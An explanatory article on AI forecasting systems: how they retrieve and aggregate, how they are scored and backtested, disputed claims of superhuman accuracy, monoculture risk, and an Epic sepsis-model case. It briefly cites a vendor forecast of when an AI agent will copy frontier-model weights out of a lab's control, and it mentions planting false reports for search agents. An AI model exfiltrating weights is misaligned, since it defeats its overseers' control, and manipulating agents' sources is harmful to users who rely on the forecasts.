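# Risks of widespread reliance on AI forecasters

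## What AI forecasters are and who relies on them

An AI forecaster answers questions about the future with a probability or another number. It reasons using one or more large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user might ask whether the US Federal Reserve will cut interest rates before July 2027. The system searches the news and, minutes later, returns a percentage with a written explanation.

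Computers have forecast electricity demand for decades from long series of past measurements. No such series exists for most questions about elections, wars, new laws or company takeovers. People who forecast these have to study the particular case and use their judgement, and for a long time hardly anyone checked their accuracy, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to do in the 1980s. The columnist Tim Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock found subject specialists did barely better than chance. Tetlock later described a small group who did much better, called superforecasters, whose forecasts have repeatedly ranked among the most accurate in scored tournaments. As of late 2026, the best AI forecasters score about as well as superforecasters on standard tournament questions, though researchers still dispute the comparison. Several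 start-ups sell AI forecasts to any paying customer.

### From a question to a probability

The basic design of AI forecasters goes back at least to 2024, when researchers built a system that searched for information, made several forecasts and aggregated them (*Two Heads Are Better Than One*, 2026). In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) express the task as estimating P(Z = 1 | I), where Z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and I is the information available before the forecast. A forecast can therefore go wrong before any reasoning starts if the event is badly defined or the information is poor.

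The resolution rule defines Z. It is the written test someone will later use to decide whether the answer is yes. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog post of July 2026, the blogger wanted to know whether a new philanthropic project would succeed in ending the common cold. "Succeed" is too vague to score, so the question became whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Even that wording was ambiguous, so a human superforecaster gave a range. The blogger used a system from the start-up FutureSearch, whose manual, *Forecast*, advises customers to copy a prediction market's rules word for word because the clauses that look like boilerplate often determine the outcome.

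The next step is retrieval, in which the system searches for documents and adds them to the model's input. Most current systems divide this work among several agents, which are copies of a language model that run a search, read the results and use them to choose the next search. FutureSearch assigns three to six agents to a question, depending on the price, according to its *multi_agent*. On the question about colds, three agents had read 16 websites after two minutes, and the finished answer cited 212 sources.

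That is far more text than the final step needs, so the system has to select and condense it. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the system built by Mantic, a London start-up, does this. To predict whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, its search agents would look for reports on the military build-up in the Caribbean, statements by President Trump and the state of the Venezuelan economy. The system then summarises the findings in one prompt for a second model, which makes the prediction. Information left out of the summary can't affect the forecast unless the second model learned it in training.

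Some systems ask the second model for a percentage. Mantic instead has it describe several scenarios that could lead to the event, each with a weight and a spread of likely dates. The software combines these into a curve of probability over time and uses it to find the chance that the event happens before the deadline.

The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so builders run it several times. *Scaffolding vs reinforcement finetuning for AI forecasting* describes a hobby-sized system with three teams, each with a researcher and a forecaster, and an aggregator that stops once the predictions have converged to within 2% over two rounds. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a supervisor agent that investigates why the runs disagree before settling on a forecast. The practice is close to standard. In the autumn 2025 bot tournament run by Metaculus, a public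 forecasting site, 86% of the winners combined several forecasts, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven analyses by Metaculus. The winners made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others.

AI forecasters usually then apply a statistical correction to the raw forecast. *AIA Forecaster* uses Platt scaling, which in its simplest form multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of √3, one of the values tested in the report, a raw 70% becomes 81% and a raw 30% becomes 19%. FutureSearch keeps its yes-or-no forecasts between 3% and 97%. This reduces the penalty to its score when a confident forecast is wrong, but it makes the product a poor guide to rare disasters, because an event with a true chance of one in a thousand would get a forecast of 3%.

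Two further features of FutureSearch's product can make its forecasts less independent. FutureSearch recommends in its manual that customers include the current market price when they ask about a question that traders are already betting on, but a forecast that takes the price into account is no longer a separate check on the market. The system also runs what the company calls a world model, a last pass that reconciles each answer with what it has learned from thousands of other forecasts. FutureSearch reports that this pass improved all nine forecasters it tried on its own benchmark, four of them significantly. By default, the pass draws on the customer's earlier forecasts and on published ones, so customers who need forecasts to stay independent of each other have to switch it off.

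### Scoring, calibration and crowds

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. Take a forecast of 70%:

A forecast of 70% scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.70 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25, as *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* points out.

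A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events it puts at 70% occur. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very accurate. A calibrated forecaster who only ever said 70% would have an average Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Xu and colleagues therefore describe the aim as forecasts that are as sharp as possible, meaning as close to 0 or 100% as the evidence supports, while remaining calibrated. Neither quality can be judged from a single result. It takes many resolved questions to tell a good 70% from a poor 60%, and the one about colds will not resolve until 2040.

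The blogger could not wait that long, so they compared forecasts instead. FutureSearch gave 7%, a rival system from the start-up Preseen gave 8.8%, and the human superforecaster gave 5–10%. How much their agreement should reassure us depends on whether the three could have been wrong in different ways, and the wisdom of crowds depends on the same condition.

Averaging forecasts can improve accuracy when the forecasters make different errors. If two events both happen, and forecaster A gave them 90% and 50% while forecaster B gave them 50% and 90%, each forecaster has a Brier score of 0.13 (lower is better). Their average forecast, 70% for each event, scores 0.09. If B had given the same figures as A, the average would score 0.13, no better than A alone. Metaculus' *FAQ* says that individual biases balance out in its crowd forecast "provided the whole group is not biased in the same way".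 When Mantic combined models from different companies, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar predictions that mixing the two brought little benefit.

### Who uses them

Most public information about who buys AI forecasts comes from people with a financial stake in selling them. Mantic co-founder Toby Shevlane told AFP, in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that some customers already use Mantic's forecasts in trading decisions. In the same article, Preseen co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky said that hedge funds are normally the quickest to buy. Aaron Rosenberg, who sits on Mantic's board and whose firm led its funding round, said in CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026) that hedge funds and trading firms were particularly eager, and that some companies and government agencies had already integrated Mantic's system.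 Mantic declined to name its customers.

AFP reports that, outside finance, Mantic provides a large American company with likely scenarios for regulation in its sector and has also worked for the British government. The article names neither the company nor the department, and it gives no example of a decision that depended on a forecast. FutureSearch's home page, *Forecast any outcomes or decisions*, quotes satisfied customers, including the head of a research nonprofit and the founding attorney of a small law firm, but identifies them only by job title. Several praise the company's research without mentioning forecasts. FutureSearch's own trading is easier to inspect because it publishes its positions, including the losing ones.

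Other uses are public. Tetlock is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause disasters of various sizes. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports the project's estimate of less than a 0.5% chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people by 2030. Metaculus has released Autocast, a tool that accepts almost any question. Hanania describes trying it on the probability of a war between the United States and China in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections*.

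Barclays, Citi, Deutsche Bank and Standard Chartered have adopted a model from Ant International for currency and cash-flow management, according to *Ant International's FalconTST 2.0 targets cross-sector forecasting* (in Disrupts, a trade publication). This is the clearest case of large, named institutions sharing a supplier, but it falls just outside the definition of AI forecasters because the model extrapolates series of numbers and does not read the news. None of these accounts gives the number of organisations that depend on AI forecasters proper, so widespread reliance is for now a prospect that the sellers describe and hope for.

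### The case for relying on them

FutureSearch charges $0.25 to $3 for a quick forecast that takes three to five minutes, and $2 to $5 for a thorough one that takes five to ten. The blogger paid $8 in July. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to an Economist article republished by the Hindustan Times.

This comparison still understates the value of AI forecasters, because for most questions nobody would have hired a human team. Astral Codex Ten observes that someone who reads about a charity hoping to end the common cold won't commission a panel to assess its chances, but may well spend a few dollars and five minutes on an AI forecast. The realistic alternative is a hunch. FutureSearch's manual includes a case that a human forecasting firm would probably not take, in which a couple is bidding on a house in outer Melbourne. Offering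 an extra $5,000 raises the estimated chance of acceptance by 11 percentage points, and a faster settlement raises it by 7.

AI forecasters have other advantages. Prediction markets cover only a small set of questions of general interest, and their traders exploit loopholes in the wording, whereas an AI forecaster takes the user's own question. It also lists its sources, so a sceptical user can check them. Developers can test it repeatedly on the same past questions by giving it a snapshot of the information available at the time, which is impossible with people who remember what happened. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, people who dismiss a human pundit's 11% as absurdly exact will accept the same figure from a computer. The blog counts this as an advantage, which it is when the figure is good, but people would trust a bad figure just as much.

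The case for AI forecasters is strongest on well-defined questions that resolve within months, because the test results come from such questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* was written in November 2026 after conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is president. It lists kinds of forecasting where AI's ability remains to be shown, including long-range forecasts, forecasts of AI progress, and conditional forecasts, which assume that some other event or action takes place. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

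Vendors sell conditional forecasts. One of FutureSearch's examples asks when an AI agent will first copy the weights of a near-frontier model out of a laboratory's control, with and without a new law. The median date is October 2029 with the law and August 2028 without it, and the company concludes that the law would delay the event by about thirteen and a half months. But the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is 2027 to 2035 with the law and 2027 to 2033 without it. The evidence does not support stating the delay to the nearest half-month.

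### One user's mistake and everyone's

If the couple in Melbourne trusts a bad forecast, they lose a house, but buyers with other advisers are unaffected. Errors can harm many people at once when they all rely on the same forecast, or on forecasts that tend to be wrong at the same time.

Suppose a hundred companies each need to know whether a shipping route will close, and any forecast has a one-in-ten chance of missing the closure. If the companies use forecasters whose errors are unrelated, about ten of them will be unprepared when the route closes, and those ten can hire ships from the rest. If all hundred rely on one forecast, there is a one-in-ten chance that none of them will be prepared. The average number of unprepared companies is the same in both cases, and so is each company's own record, so no company could discover the shared risk by checking its forecaster's accuracy.

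A monoculture is a situation in which many decision-makers depend on the same model, or on models that make similar errors. It can arise even if every customer chooses sensibly, since each has reason to buy the forecaster with the best score.

Some hazards of AI forecasting can harm a single user and grow with the number of users, while others arise only when many people rely on the forecasts. Accuracy in tournaments may not carry over to the questions that people pay to have answered. Users may accept an AI's forecast instead of checking it themselves, a tendency called automation bias. Models from different companies may make errors in the same direction on the same questions, so that a second opinion adds confidence but no information. Someone who wants to move a forecast can plant false reports where the search agents will find them, and has more reason to do so the more people act on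 the result. A forecast can also change the chance of the event it predicts, as when depositors read that a bank will probably fail and withdraw their money. People who stop making forecasts may lose the ability to make them. They may also lose what Harford regards as much of the value of the exercise, which is that it gets experts and decision-makers to think a problem through together.

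## Claims that AI forecasts better than people

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, announced FiveThirtyNine, an AI forecaster that it called superhuman. The system ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) described a simple procedure in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*. They prompted the model to behave like an AI that was superhuman at forecasting, search for news and opinion articles, weigh reasons for and against the event, and check its first probability before settling on a final one.

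Phan and colleagues tested the AI forecaster FiveThirtyNine on 177 Metaculus questions whose answers they already knew. It got 87.7% right, plus or minus 1.4 points, and the crowd of human forecasters got 87.0%, a difference of about one question. The researchers reasoned that crowds of experienced forecasters are mostly superhuman, so a system that equals a crowd is superhuman too.

This kind of accuracy only measures whether a forecast falls on the correct side of 50%, so forecasts of 51% and 99% count the same. The Brier score distinguishes between them, and on that measure the bot compares less well with the crowd. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the bot's raw forecasts scored 0.0999 and the crowd's 0.0952, where lower is better. The bot beat the crowd, with a score of 0.0934, only after its developers applied Platt scaling, a statistical correction that many AI forecasters use.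 They did not apply it to the crowd's forecasts.

Critics responded within days. Danny Halawi, a researcher who had published his own forecasting system, informally tried to reproduce the result on other questions and could not. FutureSearch, which sells a competing product, examined four papers that made similar claims. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) reported that the company found similar problems in all four, including signs that the models had received information from after the forecast date.

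Phan and colleagues had defended the word "superhuman" in the announcement. They wrote that they meant accuracy at around the level of a crowd, not that the bot was superhuman in every respect. They compared it to image classifiers, which researchers call superhuman on a standard test even though doctored pictures fool them. They acknowledged that the bot did poorly on very recent events and would answer even an invalid question. The version posted on the forum LessWrong, *AI forecasting bots incoming*, introduced it as just "an AI forecasting bot". These statements did not settle whether the bot had matched the crowd without help from later information.

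### How the future leaks into a test on past questions

The most reliable way to test a forecaster is to ask it about events that haven't happened yet and wait. Developers who want faster results run a backtest, in which they ask about past events and withhold everything people learned after a chosen date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that withholding all of that information is hard.

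Sometimes the choice of questions in a backtest reveals the answers. Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a developer used the question in a 2025 backtest. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have an answer by 2025 only if that answer was no. A model that detects the backtest can therefore answer correctly without information about her health. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of fault in at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's data set and at least 10% of those in another.

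Questions that developers write after the fact from news reports can reveal their own answers, because the news covers things that happened. One data set included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Even simple classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that data set correctly by picking up on such clues.

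Later information is harder to keep out of search results. Web pages can change without changing their publication dates, and search engines often get those dates wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, restricting the results to January–September 2024, and got a page dated 14 January that mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Correctly dated pages can also leak information through their order, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 returned prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

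A model's training data may also extend past the cutoff its developer states. Phan and colleagues relied on GPT-4o's stated cutoff of October 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o that its knowledge ran to November, it correctly described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. They could not rule out a lucky guess, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible visit. Their safest remedy is to use only questions about events after the model's release.

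A little leakage does not necessarily ruin a test. *AIA Forecaster* reports leaks in 1.65% of its system's search results and a score slightly better than the median superforecaster's, 0.108 against 0.111. But a few leaks could be enough to reverse a difference that small. Paleka and colleagues concede that they have no proof that the faults they found inflated the published results.

### Why a good score may not carry over

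A test with no leaks can still reward copying rather than forecasting skill. Many test questions come from prediction markets, where people have already posted forecasts. A system that finds and repeats those forecasts will match the human crowd but will be of little use on a question that no crowd has considered.

Contests also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system that makes forecasts in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners and gets a middling score either way. A forecaster that treats one candidate's victory as certain has about an even chance of an excellent score, and so a better chance of finishing first in a large field. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to structuring his answers to maximise his chance of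 winning. Anyone who buys a winning system may therefore get one that ranked first because it was overconfident.

Paleka and colleagues examined a version of ForecastBench, a leading test of AI forecasters, in which 3,220 of the 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts and followed a few templates. A high average score on such a set may be little evidence of how well an AI forecasts company mergers or new laws.

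Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions from prediction markets, 25 in each of six subjects, and found large differences between subjects. Without access to news, GPT-5 got 84% right on geopolitics and 52% on sports. Adding news articles raised accuracy on some subjects and lowered it on others. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40% on entertainment. One model correctly interpreted "MATS" as an academic programme until search results filled its input with pages about the Mid-America Trucking Show. The exact figures deserve little weight, because the models date from 2025 and, with 25 questions per subject, each answer moves a score by four points. But an average over all subjects would hide even differences this large.

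### Parity on ForecastBench

Better evidence came in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench uses questions about future events, which removes the main source of leakage, and it is the only major test that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, built by the start-up Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers usually reject equality only when the p-value is below 0.05.

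Failing to find a difference does not show that none exists. The institute described its results as more consistent with parity than with AI being better. Half the questions in each round are dataset questions, which a program generates from series such as share prices and conflict counts. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on those in May. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often require judgement about one-off events. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on these questions.

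The comparison includes much less data on humans than on AI systems. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis with published code, Dominus (2026) counted 39 superforecasters, who all forecast on a single day in July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. In later rounds, the AI systems answered up to 3,076 other questions. The institute adjusts scores for question difficulty so that they can be compared, but it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. It planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

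Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, objected that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers. In *Not So Fast*, the company argued that discussion and updating are essential to how superforecasters work, and cited research in which teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the result, but the objection is fair, because ForecastBench compared current AI systems with a limited version of what a client would get from a human team.

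Copying market prices is a more serious concern. On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market's price from ten days before the forecast is due. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus therefore tested whether forecasters did better than they would have by repeating the price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest, and the superforecasters had also seen the prices.

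Dominus also looked at the institute's own baseline models, which forecast the same questions with and without the market price. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. The baseline models could not search the news, so commercial systems should do better than 51.5 without a price. But AI forecasters are most attractive for questions that no market covers, where a customer has no price to supply. The ranking on market questions does not measure how well the leading systems would do without one.

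### Live contests against people

Since 2024, Metaculus has compared its best bots with paid professional forecasters on questions about future events. It hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots cannot copy them. The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the human team. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the human team did better.

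| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

Professional forecasters were clearly beating the bots in the quarter when the Center for AI Safety announced its superhuman forecaster. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported in December that the gap had almost closed by the summer. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. Combining forecasts from the ten best bots helped, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a customer can't assume that any given AI forecaster performs as well as the best.

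These comparisons have had less publicity than the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest in which people and bots compete. Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer 2026 Cup. On 5 September an AI won for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four start-ups that had raised a combined total of more than $15 million.

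The Cup has only about fifty questions, which is too few to separate good forecasters. Metaculus' spring comparison gives a realistic figure for how much scores vary. Over 99 questions, its 95% interval extended 3.62 points either side of the average, which implies that the gap between the two teams varied from question to question with a standard deviation of about 18 points. Assume the same spread for two forecasters in the Cup, and treat the questions as independent:

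Standard error over 50 questions = 18 / √50 ≈ 2.5 points

95% margin of error ≈ 1.96 × 2.5 ≈ 5 points

The ten best bots in the spring tournament averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points, so a five-point margin of error covers most of that range. If one forecaster is truly two points per question better than another, the weaker one will still finish ahead in about 22% of fifty-question contests. Reducing the margin of error to two points would take more than 300 questions. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because individual forecasters vary more than teams of ten and one event can decide several questions.

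Past rankings show the same instability. Only two of the top ten human entrants in the spring Cup were still in the top ten partway through the summer Cup. One of Preseen's bots had dropped from the spring top ten to 40th. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares these tournaments to exhibition matches and warns against concluding from them that AIs equal human forecasters. Three AIs in the top five is stronger evidence that AI forecasters as a group can compete with good human forecasters than that Liang's bot is the best of them. The people who enter are also not necessarily the best human forecasters in the world.

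The live results suggest that AI and people forecast short-term questions about equally well, but give no good evidence that AI is better in general. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will never meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance accounts for most of the remaining error. Rough parity fits their prediction, but it would also appear if AI were steadily improving and had just caught up. Astral Codex Ten expected in July that another year or two of results would show who was right.

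### Where accuracy remains unproven

The tests so far have mostly been about whether something will happen within a few months, but decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they act.

The Forecasting Research Institute's poor results for AI on conditional forecasts may be out of date, but nobody has published better ones. In November 2026, about a year after finding those results, its researchers told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual improvement and that AI was probably still worse than the top superforecasters at these questions. They were preparing a new test. Testing is slow because a conditional question can be scored only if its condition comes true, so a forecast about the effects of a law can't be scored if the law never passes. AI's performance on these questions matters all the more because conditional forecasts are one proposed remedy for forecasts that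 change their own outcomes.

**Causal questions.** Even an accurate conditional forecast may not answer a decision-maker's question. Astral Codex Ten's example is a forecast that the American economy will be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. That could be true because a bad economy helps the Democrats win and then continues, in which case voting for them did no harm. To isolate the effect of the vote, a forecaster has to hold the other causes fixed, but nobody can observe how the same country would have fared if it had voted differently. The institute is experimenting with Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the results. Even if that succeeds, applying the method to real politics would be much harder. FutureSearch added causal forecasts to its product after seeing a draft of the July blog post on AI superforecasters,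 before any such study had appeared.

**Long horizons.** The Cup covers four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out in April that the resolved questions on ForecastBench lean towards the shortest horizons. Forecasting further ahead is harder for people too. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away about as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to check. Training a model only on old documents and having it predict the decades since would avoid the wait, but such a backtest has all the opportunities for leakage described above.

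**Rare events.** The standard scores barely reflect skill at forecasting disasters. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that are coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts the outcome of every rare-event question correctly and with certainty but has no insight into the coin tosses. Its average Brier score is about 0.125, where lower is better. Another knows only the 5% frequency of the rare events but improves its score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, which brings its average to about 0.1. Developers who choose systems by average Brier score will therefore favour the second, even if a customer cares mainly about rare disasters.

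Calibration doesn't fix this. A forecaster who gives each of the 100 cardinals in a conclave a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't show which cardinals are more likely to be chosen. Calibration is also harder to check for rarer events. If a forecaster gives many risks a probability of one in a thousand, it takes thousands of resolved questions to find out whether the true figure is one in a thousand or one in three hundred.

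**AI progress.** Both superforecasters and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI improves, according to Astral Codex Ten. Some specialists count these misses as one mistake, since AI capabilities tend to advance together, and expect it to correct itself. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from how often similar things happened in the past, works badly in a field changing this fast. Instructing an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress does not help much. The institute's researchers said the forecaster then raises its estimates on every AI question without working through the consequences.

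In the most striking example, forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year. These are seven mathematical problems that carried prizes of $1 million each. Astral Codex Ten counts the forecast as a failure. In September, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the problems, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026). The announcement alone does not make the forecast a miss, because independent mathematicians would have to confirm a proof that meets the terms of the question. Even then, an event with a true chance of 5% happens one time in twenty, so the run of underestimates would be better evidence of a fault than this single case.

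### Trust in untested forecasts

Users don't see these differences in the forecasts they receive. A forecast about next month's interest rates and one about a war in 2040 arrive in the same format, with a percentage, an explanation and a list of sources. Users then extend the reputation that the system earned on one kind of question to the whole product. Hospitals similarly relied on reputation when they adopted a risk score before outsiders had tested it.

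Phan and colleagues tested FiveThirtyNine, the bot they announced in 2024, on events that resolved within about a year. In the announcement, they invited people to ask it whether China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and suggested that such systems could estimate for policymakers how likely China was to steal the weights of OpenAI's models. The test did not measure accuracy on questions like these, and the bot had no way to decline them.

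Some of the trust may be justified. Finding good sources and working out how often similar events have happened help with almost any question. Skills also carry over in other areas of machine learning. Paleka and colleagues note that image systems trained on a collection with too many dog breeds still learned to recognise other things. But they found little evidence that success on current forecasting tests transfers in the same way, and a customer cannot check whether it does until the question resolves.

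That leaves users to decide where a forecaster's competence ends, and their preferences can affect that decision. The blogger who writes Astral Codex Ten asked about the common cold in 2040 and was reassured when FutureSearch, Preseen and a human superforecaster closely agreed. The blogger also asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause in which the blogger's movement was investing heavily. FutureSearch gave it 1% and Preseen 2.2%. The blogger set these forecasts aside on the grounds that the question was outside the range where AI forecasters are probably good. That is a sound reason for doubt, but it applies equally to the forecasts about colds in 2040.

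## A hospital risk score and deference to machine probabilities

Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before independent researchers had published tests of its accuracy. Sepsis is a severe reaction to an infection, and about one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell early on whether a patient has it. Epic Systems, which supplies record-keeping software to more than half of the country's hospitals, released the model in 2018. The model updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

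The model is a logistic regression, not a language model. It multiplies facts from a patient's record by fixed weights and adds up the results. It doesn't use news or produce written explanations. Like an AI forecaster, though, it estimates the probability of an uncertain event, and people must decide how far to trust that estimate.

### What outside tests found

Epic reported that the model had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who will develop sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who won't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

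*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 adults treated at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019, and found an AUROC of 0.63. The table shows how the model did with the alert set at a score of 6, which is within the range Epic recommends.

| Group | Hospital stays |
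|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| With an alert | 6,971 |
| With sepsis | 2,552 |
| With sepsis but no alert | 1,709 |
| With sepsis and an alert | 843 |
| With sepsis and an alert, but no timely antibiotics | 183 |

The model missed 67% of the cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 sepsis patients it flagged, which left 183 whom an alert might have helped.

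Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. An order for antibiotics is good evidence that a doctor already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by detecting that suspicion, without giving the doctor any new information. This resembles the leakage in backtests of AI forecasters. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened.

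Epic disputed the findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's reply that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" set-up without the tuning a hospital does before using the model. Epic said that the researchers' low threshold suited a rapid-response team prepared to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

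The point about the 183 patients is fair, but changing the threshold wouldn't fix the model. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more than 67% of cases, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was correct under Epic's own definition of sepsis, but he considered that definition imprecise and of little clinical meaning.

Later tests supported the Michigan result. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies and got an AUROC of 0.65. The whole 95% interval, 0.61 to 0.70, is below Epic's range. One of the three studies covered nine hospitals, where the AUROC ran from 0.54 to 0.72. The two lowest figures came from the two hospitals with the most sepsis. This fits the explanation in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's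 ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model does worse where patients are sicker. Epic's separate score for patients at risk of deteriorating did almost as well in outside tests as in Epic's own, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.80.

### The revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which uses decision trees and lets each hospital retrain the model on its own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original.

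*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, consistent with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and it beat the original at every site. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

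The alerts themselves may have caused some of that accuracy. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis includes those orders, so the alert can help make its own prediction correct. The rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. Running both versions without showing doctors the alerts would have been a cleaner test, but the researchers could not because the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

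Results also vary with what counts as one forecast, since the score changes every 15 minutes. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed scores from three hospitals around Boston that had not retrained the model or shown its output to staff. They first used one score per patient, taking the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who did not develop it, the highest of the whole stay. This gave an AUROC of 0.86, but choosing the scores this way requires knowing when sepsis began, which no clinician knows at the time. When they instead tested every hour how well the score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

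Retraining seems to help. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a version trained on patients from their own hospital group and found a much smaller drop, from 0.89 to 0.84. The AUROC also depended on the definition of sepsis, with the same scores giving 0.85 on one standard definition and 0.94 on another.

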